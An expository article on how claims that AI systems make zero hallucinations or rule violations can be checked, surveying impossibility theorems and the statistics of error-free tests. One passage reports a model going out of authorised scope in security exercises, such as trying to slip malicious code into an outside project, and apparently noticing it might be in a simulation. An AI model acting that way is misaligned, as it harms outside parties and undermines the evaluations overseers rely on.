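# Verifying Zero-Hallucination and Zero-Violation Guarantees for AI Models

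## What a claim of zero errors asserts

A zero-error claim is a statement that an AI system produces no hallucinations, or no violations of its rules, over some class of inputs. Such claims appear in advertising, launch announcements and research papers. Most concern systems built on large language models, which are neural networks that learn from very large amounts of text to generate new text. These networks usually pick their words partly at random, so the same question can get a correct answer one time and a false one the next.

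OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the announcement of a model released in September 2026, makes a typical claim of zero errors. OpenAI gave the model difficult or impossible hacking exercises and measured how often it attacked a target outside the exercise. The rate was 0%, compared with 48% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. A reader could take the 0% as a record of one test, an estimate of how the model will behave for customers, or a promise that it never oversteps. Each reading requires different evidence, and ordinary testing cannot provide the evidence needed for the promise.

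### Hallucinations and violations

A hallucination is a definite statement by the system that is either false (a factuality error) or unsupported by the source the system received (a faithfulness error). *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a statement can be one kind of error without being the other. A document places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars, a user asks where the Games took place according to the document, and the model answers Paris. That answer is true but contradicts the document. If the model had answered "Mars", it would have been faithful to the document but factually wrong. A vendor who checks a summarising tool only against its input documents can therefore report zero hallucinations in good faith, even if the tool repeats every falsehood in those documents.

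Researchers disagree on what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source sentence. Later authors extended it to any fluent but wrong output. Bang and colleagues use a narrower definition. If a model whose training data end in September 2023 names Tokyo as the latest Summer Games, they call the answer unfactual but not a hallucination, because it agrees with the training data. Under the definition above, the answer is a factuality error, and the distinction matters little to a customer who relies on it.

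Liu and colleagues propose that anyone who measures hallucination should state what counts as the truth, what part of it the model had access to, and which source takes precedence when two conflict. An output then hallucinates if at least one of its claims is false by that standard. Claims that cannot be judged true or false by that standard are labeled "unknown" and do not automatically count as errors. This affects a claim of zero errors, because a summary that adds an unverifiable detail has no error under this rule but has a faithfulness error under the stricter one.

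A violation is an output or action that breaks a stated rule, such as a safety policy or a company's refund terms. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Mohandas, 2026) formalizes this and treats hallucination as one kind of violation. Each input $x$ has a set of permitted outputs, and any output $y$ outside the set is a violation. Because the model draws its output at random, each input has its own probability of a violation, $R(x)$. The formalism only works if the rule sorts outputs into permitted and forbidden. A rule such as "never promise a refund after 30 days" comes close to doing this, unlike "be helpful."

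The meaning of a zero-error claim also depends on whether it covers a model or a system. The model is the trained network alone, while the system also includes retrieval (the search that fetches documents for the model), filters, tools and checks. A filter can stop a forbidden output before it reaches anyone, and a bad search result can lead a sound model into a false answer, so zero errors in the model does not imply zero errors in the system, or the reverse. Răduță, Velicu and colleagues (2026), in *Zero Hallucination, by Construction*, claim zero hallucination only as a property that a system enforces, and concede that the model inside it will err.

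### Three meanings of "zero"

Take a shop that refunds returns within 30 days and runs a chatbot to answer questions about refunds. An error is any answer that misstates the rule. Staff put 500 typical questions to the bot, find no error, and the shop advertises "zero errors". The phrase can mean any of the following:

- Observed zero: none of the 500 answers was wrong.
- Bounded rate: among questions like those customers send, fewer than 1 in 1,000 gets a wrong answer. In Mohandas's notation, the error rate $p$ is the average of $R(x)$ over those questions, and the claim is $p < 0.001$.
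- Universal claim: no question about refunds, however worded, can get a wrong answer, so $R(x) = 0$ for every $x$ in the class.

Now suppose the bot misstates the rule whenever a customer mentions a gift card, and is right otherwise. One question in 5,000 mentions a gift card, so the chance that 500 randomly drawn questions include none is $0.9998^{500}$, or about 90%, and the staff will probably see their clean test. The claim of a bounded rate is also true, since $p$ is 0.0002. But the universal claim is false. In a year with a million questions, the bot misinforms everyone who asks about a gift card, which is about 200 people.

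Observing zero errors in a test also doesn't establish that the error rate is below the advertised ceiling. A bot that errs on 1 question in 200, five times that ceiling, still has about an 8% chance of answering 500 questions without a mistake. The lowest ceiling that a clean test can support, called an upper confidence bound, depends on the number of questions. The universal claim is even harder to support, because theorems rule it out altogether for some broad classes of questions.

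OpenAI itself interprets its 0% result modestly. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanies the model, explains that the test placed two decoy services beside unusually hard exercises. OpenAI writes that a zero on this test "does not establish that Astra would respect every authorization boundary in real-world settings". The launch announcement reports the 0% without this caveat.

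### One error against many correct answers

A claim of zero errors is universal, so a single confirmed error refutes it. No number of correct answers on a sample of inputs can prove it, because the untested inputs remain and because a system that chooses words at random may later fail on a question it has answered correctly. Testing can prove the claim only if the inputs are few enough to test completely and the system always returns the same output for the same input. A mathematical proof about how the system works can also establish it.

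An error refutes a claim only if the claim covers it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, independently tested Astra on hard security exercises with internet access apparently left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, the model went out of scope, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into an outside software project. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still went out of scope in 2 of 500 runs. These results do not refute OpenAI's 0% figure, which covers a different set of inputs. They do count against the broader belief, which a reader might have based on that figure, that Astra stays within its authorised scope. This evidence is uncertain because the environment was a simulation, the model often considered that possibility in its written reasoning, and the institute does not yet know how much this affected the model's behaviour.

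An apparent error must be confirmed before it can refute a claim of zero errors. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that an answer that doesn't match the reference answer word for word may be a valid alternative missing from the reference list. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) measured how often models invent the names of software packages, which are ready-made code that programmers install by name. Earlier versions of the study listed 127 names as invented by all five tested models, but a recheck found that 26 of them came from correct code that loaded a real package under a name different from its installation name.

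One error is weak evidence against a claim that the error rate is no higher than a stated bound. If the shop's bot errs on exactly 1 question in 1,000, a test of 500 questions will turn up at least one error about 39% of the time. A claim that doesn't state which inputs it covers is hard to refute with any number of errors, because the vendor can always reply that the failed questions weren't covered.

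### What a claim must fix before anyone can check it

The attorney general of Texas reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises hospital patients' records, over an advertised "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. Fox reported in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company* that the company must either disclose what such a metric means and how it calculated the number, or hire an independent auditor. The advertised phrase does not specify what makes a hallucination severe or what unit the 100,000 refers to.

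A claim is checkable once it fixes these six things:

1. the version of the system and its settings
2. the class of inputs
3. the definition of an error
4. the judge, meaning the person, program or model that decides whether an output is an error
5. the treatment of abstentions, the cases where the system declines to answer or act
6. the unit of counting: claim, response or conversation

Test settings can change a result more than one might expect. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hallucination rate in Astra's launch announcement changed from 4.2% to 2% and back within about a day. OpenAI attributed such changes to the exact checkpoint (the saved state of the model), the software around it and the particular test run. Two Stanford researchers told Forlini that the system card did not give the number of test items. A rate of zero can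 also change with the settings. In OpenAI's tests of simulated office work, Astra's rate of disrupting a service was 0.0% in the basic set-up and 0.3% when the model had instructions on when to ask the user for approval, which should have made it more careful. Chance may well explain the difference, but anyone quoting the 0.0% should say which set-up it came from.

The class of inputs has to specify the length of a conversation as well as its subject. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) tested a range of models in three-turn conversations and found that, when the task called for citations, hallucinations became more frequent in later turns, partly because models repeated their own earlier mistakes. A result of zero errors on single questions therefore does not extend to long conversations.

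The same study shows how much the error rate depends on the definition of an error. Fan and colleagues checked separately whether a cited work exists and whether it supports what the model attributes to it. On research questions, GPT-5.2 with reasoning and web search failed the existence check on 6.4% of claims and the support check on 51.6%. A vendor who counts only invented references as hallucinations therefore starts with a much lower error rate than one who also checks whether the references support the claims. Checking support still leaves some doubt about the judgments themselves, since the study's two human annotators agreed on 92.5% of the support decisions.

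The unit of counting can change the error rate even when everyone agrees on which statements are false. Suppose the refund bot holds 5 conversations of 4 responses each, every response makes 5 claims, and 4 of the 100 claims are false. If each false claim is in a different conversation, then 4 of the 20 responses and 4 of the 5 conversations contain an error.

| Unit | With an error | Total | Rate |
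|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | 4 | 100 | 4% |
| Response | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| Conversation | 4 | 5 | 80% |

If all 4 false claims had been in one response, the error rates would be 4% of claims, 5% of responses and 20% of conversations. With no false claims, all three rates would be zero, but the unit would still matter, because "no errors in 100 claims" sounds like a larger test than "no errors in 5 conversations", even though both describe the same test here.

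Churilov's data contain a reversal of this kind. Of the five models, GPT-5.4-mini had the highest rate of invented packages per package mentioned, 5.02%, and the lowest per response, 2.15%. This is mainly because it refused or returned no usable code on 31.51% of the prompts, and a response without code cannot name an invented package. Excluding those responses raises its rate per response to about 3.1% and moves it from lowest to third lowest.

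### The system that always abstains

A chatbot that responds to every question with "I don't know" never states a falsehood, so its hallucination rate over all inputs is exactly zero, and the universal claim also holds for it. If only answered questions are counted, the rate is undefined because it is zero divided by zero. Mohandas limits the rate of violations among the outputs a system returns, so the limit applies only where the system returns something.

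Systems in use can go part of the way in this direction. *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026) reports a hallucination rate of 0% for two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, with only an instruction to abstain when evidence was lacking. With that instruction, the models also declined 10% of the questions they had the evidence to answer.

Abstention can also make two equally knowledgeable models look very different. In *KGHaluBench* (2026), which tests knowledge of people, places and other entities, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B each gave a correct description in 38.80% of cases, but their hallucination rates were 30.00% and 58.67%. The models abstained in the remaining cases, about 31% for Llama and under 3% for Gemma. Among the questions each model tried to answer, the hallucination rates are roughly 44% and 60%, which reduces the gap from 29 percentage points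 to 17.

A zero therefore means little without its coverage, the share of inputs on which the system gave a definite answer or acted. "No errors in 500 questions" describes a useful bot if it answered 490 of them, but is almost uninformative if it answered 12. Abstaining may not even prevent violations. If the shop's rules require the bot to grant a refund to anyone who returns goods within 30 days, a bot that declines every request breaks them each time such a customer writes in.

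## Which zero-error guarantees mathematics rules out

A system that always abstains makes no errors, so no theorem can show that every AI system hallucinates. Each theorem in this field shows that a system cannot combine zero errors with some particular property, such as answering every question or matching the statistics of its training text.

### Forced answers

In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Alan Turing proved that some classes of yes-or-no questions are undecidable, meaning that no computer program answers every question in the class correctly. A computable system that must answer yes or no to every question in such a class is therefore sometimes wrong. A system is computable in this sense if a program could reproduce it, it always stops, and it gives the same answer to the same question. A language model that picks words at random meets this condition once someone fixes its random numbers.

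Suppose a system F answers yes or no to every question of the form "If this program receives its own text as input, will it print NO?" A programmer can then write a program D that takes a program's text as input, asks F this question about that program, and prints F's answer as YES or NO. When D receives its own text, F must answer the question about D itself. If F answers yes, D prints YES instead of NO, so F is wrong. If F answers no, D prints NO, so F is wrong in this case too.

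Correcting this one answer doesn't help, because the corrected system is a new F, and the programmer can write a new D against it. F must err on infinitely many questions. If it erred on only finitely many, a table of corrections would turn it into a perfect system, which cannot exist. But the argument requires infinitely many possible questions. If a vendor caps the length of a question, the number of possible questions is finite, and a table could in principle hold the right answer to each, though it would be far too large to build.

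### A truth constructed against the model

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) make a related argument about language models in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. They represent the truth as a computable function $f$ that assigns one correct output to every input, and a model as a program that changes as it receives more examples of $f$. They say the model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it gives a wrong output for at least one input.

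The proof lists every version of every model in some class as $h_0, h_1, h_2, \dots$ and every possible input as $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$. It then defines the correct answers $f$ so that $f(s_i)$ differs from the output of $h_i$ on $s_i$ for every $i$. Every version is now wrong at least once. To make each version wrong infinitely often, the proof requires $f(s_i)$ to differ from the outputs of $h_0$ through $h_i$ on $s_i$. Version $h_k$ is then wrong on $s_k$ and on every later input.

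The proof starts from the models and constructs a truth that contradicts them. For any single computable truth, an error-free program exists by the definition of "computable". So the theorem rules out a training procedure that ends without errors whatever the truth is. Xu and colleagues also conclude that nobody can eliminate hallucination from real language models, since the paper's formal world is part of the real one. That step is weak because the theorem guarantees that some truth contradicts a given model, but not that medicine or a shop's refund terms contain such a truth.

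For a related reason, existing models cannot complete some ordinary-looking tasks. Listing every string of $n$ letters from a two-letter alphabet takes at least $2^n$ steps (about $10^{15}$ for $n = 50$), but the running time of current models grows much more slowly than $2^n$ as the input gets longer.

Xu and colleagues also limit their result to models that learn the truth only from examples of inputs and outputs, so it does not apply to a model that consults a database or follows programmed rules. The older argument about forced answers still applies to such a system if all its parts are programs.

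### Abstention and coverage

The program D makes F fail only because F must answer yes or no. *Hallucination, Abstention, and Computable Inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) examines what happens if F may also abstain. In the paper, a system is sound if none of its definite answers is wrong, and it covers a set of questions if it gives a definite answer to every question in it. A system can be sound by always abstaining, so the important question is how large a set a sound system can cover.

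A modified version of D prints YES if F answers yes, and NO if F answers no or abstains. When D receives its own text, a definite answer from F is wrong, as before. If F abstains, it avoids the error, but D then prints NO and stops, so F has abstained on a question that running D would settle. Therefore F cannot be sound and also give a definite answer for every program that prints YES or NO, even if it may abstain on all programs that run forever.

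The programs that print NO and the programs that print YES form a computably inseparable pair, which means that no program can sort all inputs into two groups with all of one set in the first group and all of the other in the second. Imamura observes that a sound system covering both sides would do this sorting, since the inputs it answers yes to would make up the first group. No computable system can therefore be sound and cover both sides of such a pair. In his main example, the pair is the provable statements and the refutable statements of a consistent theory that is rich enough for Gödel's incompleteness theorem, as refined by Rosser. A system that always responds and never errs must abstain on some statements that the theory proves or refutes.

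The theorem doesn't give the size of this loss. A system could run each program for one minute and abstain if the program has not finished. It would make no errors, and a longer time limit would increase its coverage, but no limit would be enough for every program that eventually stops. Removing the time limit would give full coverage of the pair, but the system would never respond to a question about a program that runs forever. Imamura shows that for some harder pairs, even allowing the system to never respond to some questions is not enough.

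He also states an exception for decidable theories, in which a program can settle every statement. One example is Presburger arithmetic, the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication. The obstruction does not apply in such a domain, so a system can in principle answer every question correctly. The computation may still be impractical. Xu and colleagues note that the time needed for Presburger arithmetic grows at least doubly exponentially with the length of the statement. Other decidable questions are quick to settle, such as whether a customer returned goods within 30 days.

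### Infinitely many errors at a negligible rate

A model can make errors on infinitely many questions and still have a very low error rate. Suppose the first question on an endless list has probability 1/2 of being asked, the second 1/4, the third 1/8, and so on. A model that answers only the first twenty correctly is wrong on infinitely many questions, but its error rate is less than one in a million.

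Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) use this fact to answer the argument from computability in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. They first strengthen the negative result by proving that every computable language model errs infinitely often on one fixed truth, the same for all models. They then prove that some training method can push the error rate $p$ below any chosen level above zero, with a probability as close to 1 as desired. This holds for any truth and any distribution of inputs, provided that the training data are correct, plentiful enough and from the same distribution as the inputs the model will face.

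The program in their proof memorises every question and answer in the training data and returns an empty text for anything else. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many short ones, so with enough data the program has stored almost everything anyone will ask. In the worst case, the amount of data needed is enormous, because it grows with the length of the questions as fast as the number of possible texts. With 27 symbols, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ texts of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues prove that no method can do much better without assumptions about language.

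Nobody could build a useful product this way, and they do not suggest it. They argue that when a real model hallucinates often, its data or algorithm is the cause, because the theorems about computability would allow a far lower rate. Those theorems rule out some universal claims but set no minimum error rate.

### Facts that appear once in training

A different group of theorems does set a minimum error rate for base models. These are language models that have only been through pretraining, where they learn to predict a large body of text. Developers then adjust them in post-training, partly to reduce their errors.

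Kalai and Vempala (2024) begin *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* by observing that a model will sometimes output a falsehood if it gives every possible text a positive probability. If a chatbot samples from such a model without a filter, the probability of an error $R(x)$ is above zero for every question $x$, so the universal claim fails. The rate could still be tiny, so they ask how large it must be.

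Their answer depends on calibration. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days for which the forecast was 30%. A language model is calibrated in their sense if the statements it generates with a given probability appear, on average, with that same probability in the kind of text it learned from. For $n$ training documents, they prove that with a probability of at least 99%

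$$\text{hallucination rate} \;\ge\; \widehat{MF} - \text{miscalibration} - \frac{300\,|\text{facts}|}{|\text{possible hallucinations}|} - \frac{7}{\sqrt{n}}.$$

Here $\widehat{MF}$ is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by $n$. Alan Turing and I. J. Good used the same fraction to estimate the probability that the next item sampled will be new. If 20% of the facts in a sample appear only once, about 20% of future facts will be new. A calibrated model must therefore give about 20% of its probability to statements outside its training data. The model cannot distinguish the true statements from the false ones, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of that 20% goes to falsehoods.

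The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that falsehoods greatly outnumber facts, and that the facts are arbitrary. No rule or pattern reveals an arbitrary fact, such as what a stranger had for lunch last Tuesday. Kalai and Vempala find no statistical reason for errors about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about systematic facts such as 572 < 120523. They also find none for errors about a document given to the model, since a checker could compare the output with the document. They write that their result should not be read as showing that hallucination is inevitable.

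### The "is it valid?" test

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extend this result to other kinds of error. They compare generating text with the easier task of judging whether a given text is valid. Any base model can do the second task: label a text valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and invalid otherwise. A model that rarely generates errors must then be a good judge of validity, so if good judgment is impossible, errors are unavoidable. In its simplest form the inequality is

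$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta.$$

- $\text{err}$ is the probability that the base model generates an error.
- $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of wrong labels in the "is it valid?" test. Half of the test texts come from the training distribution, all of them valid, and half are errors picked uniformly at random. The threshold for the label "valid" is a probability of $1/|E|$.
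- $|V|$ and $|E|$ are the numbers of valid and erroneous texts among all plausible ones. Their ratio is small if there are many more ways to be wrong than right.
- $\delta$ measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the probability that the model gives to all the texts labelled valid and the probability that those texts have in the training distribution.

The proof is short. The test labels an error as valid only if the model gives it a probability above the threshold $1/|E|$, so the share of errors with the wrong label is at most the model's total probability of generating those errors. The share of valid texts with the wrong label is within $\delta$ of the probability that the model gives to everything below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of that probability, since each has at most $1/|E|$, and errors account for the rest. The model's probabilities for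 errors above and below the threshold add up to $\text{err}$, so the two shares sum to at most $\text{err} + |V|/|E| + \delta$. This sum equals $2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$, because $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the average of the two shares.

A question about someone's birthday has 364 wrong dates and two valid responses, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose that 20% of the birthday examples in the training data are the only mention of that person's birthday, and that the training text always gives a date. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of future questions will be about people whose birthdays the model has never seen. The validity test can do no better than chance for those people, so $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is at least about 10%. The model's error rate is then at least $2 \times 10\% - 2/364 - \delta$, or about 19.5% if the model is calibrated.

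For a finite amount of data, Kalai and colleagues subtract a further $(35 + 6\ln N)/\sqrt{N}$, where $N$ is the number of training examples. The minimum error rate is then about 18% with 100 million examples and under 8% with one million. With 100,000, the formula gives a negative number, so it doesn't rule out a zero error rate. They also describe a calibrated algorithm whose error rate is close to 20% in this example, so for large $N$ no proof could raise the minimum much.

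A model can avoid errors if its $\delta$ is large enough to cancel the bound. For example, a model that gives every birthday it has learned and says "I don't know" for the other 20% of questions makes no errors. Its $\delta$ is 0.2, because it puts 20% of its probability on a response that never occurs in the training text. Pretraining discourages a large $\delta$, since the model could improve its predictions by rescaling its probabilities. Post-training does not necessarily do so, and GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning but less so afterwards, according to OpenAI plots that Kalai and colleagues reproduce.

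They therefore write that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Their counterexample is a system with a calculator and a database of questions and answers. It makes no errors, but it can answer only questions in its database, such as the chemical symbol for gold, and calculations, such as 3 + 8. It says "I don't know" to everything else.

Kalai and colleagues argue that models still guess after post-training because of how developers score them. If a correct answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined scored answers this way. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a stated level $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. At $t = 0.9$, a model loses nine points for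 a mistake, so guessing raises its expected score only if it is right more than 90% of the time. Developers can change these incentives, so the argument places no mathematical limit on what a system can achieve.

### Statements outside the training data

A model can give up calibration by abstaining, but it could also be badly calibrated and still make new statements. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, define a model's innovation rate as the probability that it outputs a statement absent from its training data. They show that under two of Kalai and Vempala's assumptions, any model with an innovation rate above zero hallucinates with high probability, whether or not it is calibrated.

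The proof is a counting argument. Suppose at most $K$ statements are true and, after training, all statements in the unseen set $U$ are equally likely to be true. Each unseen statement is then true with probability at most $K/|U|$. With a million true statements and a trillion unseen ones, that probability is at most one in a million, so any unseen statement the model might produce is almost certainly false. In this example, Das and Srivastava's bound on the rate implies that, with 99% probability, at least 99.99% of the model's new output is false.

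A larger training set does not remove this bound. One of the earlier bounds uses the same two assumptions but no longer rules anything out once the training set is large enough. Within this framework, the only sure way to avoid errors is never to output a statement absent from the training data. Answering "I don't know" does not count as an error if the training text contains that phrase.

The result depends mostly on the assumption that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which fails wherever a model can calculate or deduce an answer. The paper's experiment does little to extend the result. Das and Srivastava trained very simple word-sequence models on 2,350 customer reviews and counted an output as a hallucination if a judge decided it was not a review. The hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate for all five judges, one human and four language models, but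 this test measured whether text resembled a review, not whether it was true. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship holds for modern models.

Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, study a setting in which unseen statements do follow a pattern. The valid texts form one of a list of candidate languages, and the model must infer from examples which other texts are valid. An earlier algorithm by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan eventually produces only valid new texts, whichever language on the list is the true one, but it leaves out many valid texts. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that for most lists, a broad class of generators, including those that predict one word at a time, cannot produce every valid text without also producing invalid ones. This limit disappears if the training data also include invalid texts labeled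 as such, a form of feedback that post-training can provide.

### Karpowicz's four properties

Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, makes a claim that sounds broader than any of these. The paper treats the components of a model as bidders in an auction who compete to influence the answer, and lists four desirable properties:

- Each component truthfully reports the knowledge it holds.
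- The credits and charges assigned to the components sum to zero, which is meant to prevent the answer from carrying more confidence than they supplied.
- Every component with relevant knowledge has a reason to take part.
- The answer is the best that the available knowledge allows.

The main proof uses the Green–Laffont theorem from economics, under which payments that make honest bidding worthwhile and lead to the best outcome cannot, in general, also sum to zero. To apply this theorem, Karpowicz assumes that the components hold independent private knowledge and that they all compete over at least one shared fact. Without such a fact, the conflict between the properties can disappear. The paper acknowledges that the independence assumption describes real networks poorly, because their components share many signals.

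Two further proofs drop this assumption but define the credits and charges differently. In the proof closest to real models, the credits and charges never balance, however the components behave. But if the analyst divides the network into components differently, the size of the imbalance changes while every output stays the same. An error rate depends only on outputs, so the imbalance cannot determine it. Karpowicz likewise says that the theorem establishes excess confidence under a chosen way of accounting, and that the answer may still be correct.

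One of the paper's own examples also shows that the theorem doesn't rule out a system with no factual errors. In it, a user asks about the outcome of recent negotiations, and the model has no record of it. A reply that admits this is true. It isn't the best answer, because it leaves out other information the model has about the talks, but it contains no false statement.

### Which meaning of "zero" each result touches

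Of the three meanings of "zero" (observed zero, bounded rate and universal claim), the theorems affect only the last two.

| Result | What it rules out or permits | Meaning affected |
|---|---|---|
| Forced answers | Rules out correct answers to every question in an undecidable domain | Universal claim |
| Xu and colleagues | Rules out a training procedure that is error-free for every possible truth | Universal claim |
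| Imamura | Rules out zero errors with full coverage of an inseparable pair | Universal claim, if joined to a claim of coverage |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Rules out zero errors with full breadth, for most lists of languages and without examples of errors | Universal claim, if joined to a claim of breadth |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Permits any rate above zero, given enough correct data | Bounded rate |
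| Kalai and Vempala | Rules out low rates for calibrated models on arbitrary facts seen once | Bounded rate and universal claim |
| Kalai and colleagues | Rules out low rates for calibrated base models where validity is hard to judge | Bounded rate and universal claim |
| Das and Srivastava | Makes zero errors very unlikely for models that output unseen arbitrary facts | Bounded rate and universal claim |
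| Karpowicz | Rules out four properties of the components together | None directly |

None of these theorems rules out a test result of zero errors, since a system with infinitely many possible errors can still pass a finite test. The statistical theorems do make some error-free results implausible. For example, a calibrated base model that errs on 18% of birthday questions has about a 2% chance of answering 20 randomly chosen birthday questions without a mistake.

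The theorems do not rule out even the universal claim for a shop's refund bot, because the 30-day rule is decidable and the bot can calculate the answer from the rule and the order record instead of recalling it from training. The bot still has to interpret what the customer types, and the theorems do not show that it will do so correctly.

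## What a test with no observed errors shows

The shop has to test the refund bot to find out how often it misreads customers. Suppose the staff draw $n$ questions at random from those that customers send, and the bot answers all of them correctly. If its true error rate is $p$ and the answers are independent, the chance of seeing no errors is $(1-p)^n$. Seeing no errors in 500 questions is strong evidence against an error rate of 1 in 100, since a bot with that rate would get this result only 0.7% of the time. It is very weak evidence against a rate of 1 in 1,000, since the bot would then still get this result 61% of the time.

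### The rule of three

The 95% upper confidence bound is the error rate at which a clean test has a chance of exactly 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $n \ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3$. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is close to $-p$, so the bound is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

| Clean outputs ($n$) | Exact 95% upper bound | $3/n$ | Errors per million uses at the exact bound |
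|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% | about 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 1% | about 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.0998% | 0.1% | about 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0000999% | 0.0001% | about 1 |

The shop's 500 clean answers give a bound of 0.6%, or 1 in 167. The shop needs 2,995 clean answers to support its advertised ceiling of 1 in 1,000, and ten times as many for each further tenfold reduction.

The 95% describes the method and means that if many testers used it, at most 5% of them would get a bound below the true error rate. It does not mean that this bot's error rate has a 95% chance of being below its bound, because that chance also depends on what one believed about the bot before the test. The bound is not an estimate of the error rate, which could be far lower or even zero.

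A lower confidence level makes a test look stronger because it takes fewer clean runs to certify the same failure rate. *CORE-RL* (2026), which evaluates control programs trained by trial and error, calculates that about 45 clean runs are enough to certify a failure rate of at most 5% with 90% confidence. Certifying the same rate with 95% confidence takes 59 clean runs.

Drug safety specialists use the rule of three when a suspected side effect never appears in a trial. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, the rule entered the medical literature in 1975 and regulators now require it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* says that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long.

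### One-sided and two-sided intervals

The bound above is one-sided, since it limits only how high the error rate could be. A two-sided 95% interval also has a lower end and splits the 5% risk equally between the two ends. The usual exact version is the Clopper–Pearson interval. For a clean test, the lower end of this interval is zero. Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) note in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* that the upper end comes from replacing 0.05 with 0.025 in the formula. This gives about $3.7/n$ instead of $3/n$, so two vendors with identical clean tests of 300 questions could report upper limits of 1.0% and 1.2%, both labelled "95%".

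The most common error bar, $\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$, fails here because its width is zero when the observed error rate $\hat p$ is zero. A test of 20 questions with no errors would then appear to establish a perfect system. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, found such zero-width error bars on a real benchmark of 20 questions about tool use. In their simulations with 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals of this type contained the true value only 92.5% of the time.

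The choice of formula for a confidence interval often matters little when the observed error rate is not close to zero. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that correctly identifies 264 of 300 items. The common formula gives an interval of 84.3% to 91.7%, and the Wilson interval, which behaves better near 0% and 100%, gives 83.8% to 91.2%.

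When a test has no observed errors, the upper end of the Wilson interval is $z^2/(n+z^2)$, where $z$ is 1.96 for a two-sided 95% interval. With 300 questions this is 1.26%, close to the 1.22% from Clopper–Pearson. The one-sided version uses $z = 1.645$ and gives 0.89%, which is too low because a bot with an error rate of 0.9% would pass all 300 questions 6.6% of the time, more than the permitted 5%. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson or Bayesian intervals over Clopper–Pearson because it tends to give wider intervals than necessary. That is good advice for ordinary scores, but after a test with no errors, any one-sided bound smaller than the Clopper–Pearson bound would fail too often.

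Some published guarantees use much looser formulas. *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2025) uses Hoeffding's inequality, a general result about averages of independent samples, to bound the hallucination probability of a model that plans responses to cyberattacks. After 300 samples with no hallucinations, the inequality gives a valid 95% bound of 7.1%, while the exact formula gives 0.99%. Reaching 1% with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 15,000 samples with no hallucinations.

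### From an error rate to a day of use

If each use has an independent probability $p$ of an error, the chance of at least one error in $T$ uses is

$$1 - (1-p)^T.$$

With an error rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one error in a million uses is about 63%. The expected number of errors is one, but about 37% of sets of a million uses contain none, and some contain several. Over three million uses, the chance of at least one error rises to 95%.

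Most tests are far smaller. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) examined eight suites of safety tests, the largest with 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely cited set of harmful requests, has 520. If a service that answers a million requests a day passed a test of 520 typical requests without an error, the upper bound on its error rate would be 0.57%, which allows about 5,700 errors a day. An error-free test of 2,100 such requests would still allow about 1,400 errors a day.

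By Kaur's calculation, a model that responds harmfully to 1 request in 1,000 would pass a test of AdvBench's size 59.4% of the time. At 1 in 10,000, it would pass 94.9% of the time, yet the service would produce about 100 harmful responses a day. A pass is also weak evidence that a developer has reduced the harm rate. Halving it from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000 would raise the chance of passing only from 59% to 77%.

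Suppose the service must have no more than a 5% chance of giving at least one wrong answer among a day's million. Its error rate must then be about 5 in 100 million or lower. Supporting that claim with 95% confidence requires a test of about 58 million answers with no errors, which is 58 days of the service's traffic.

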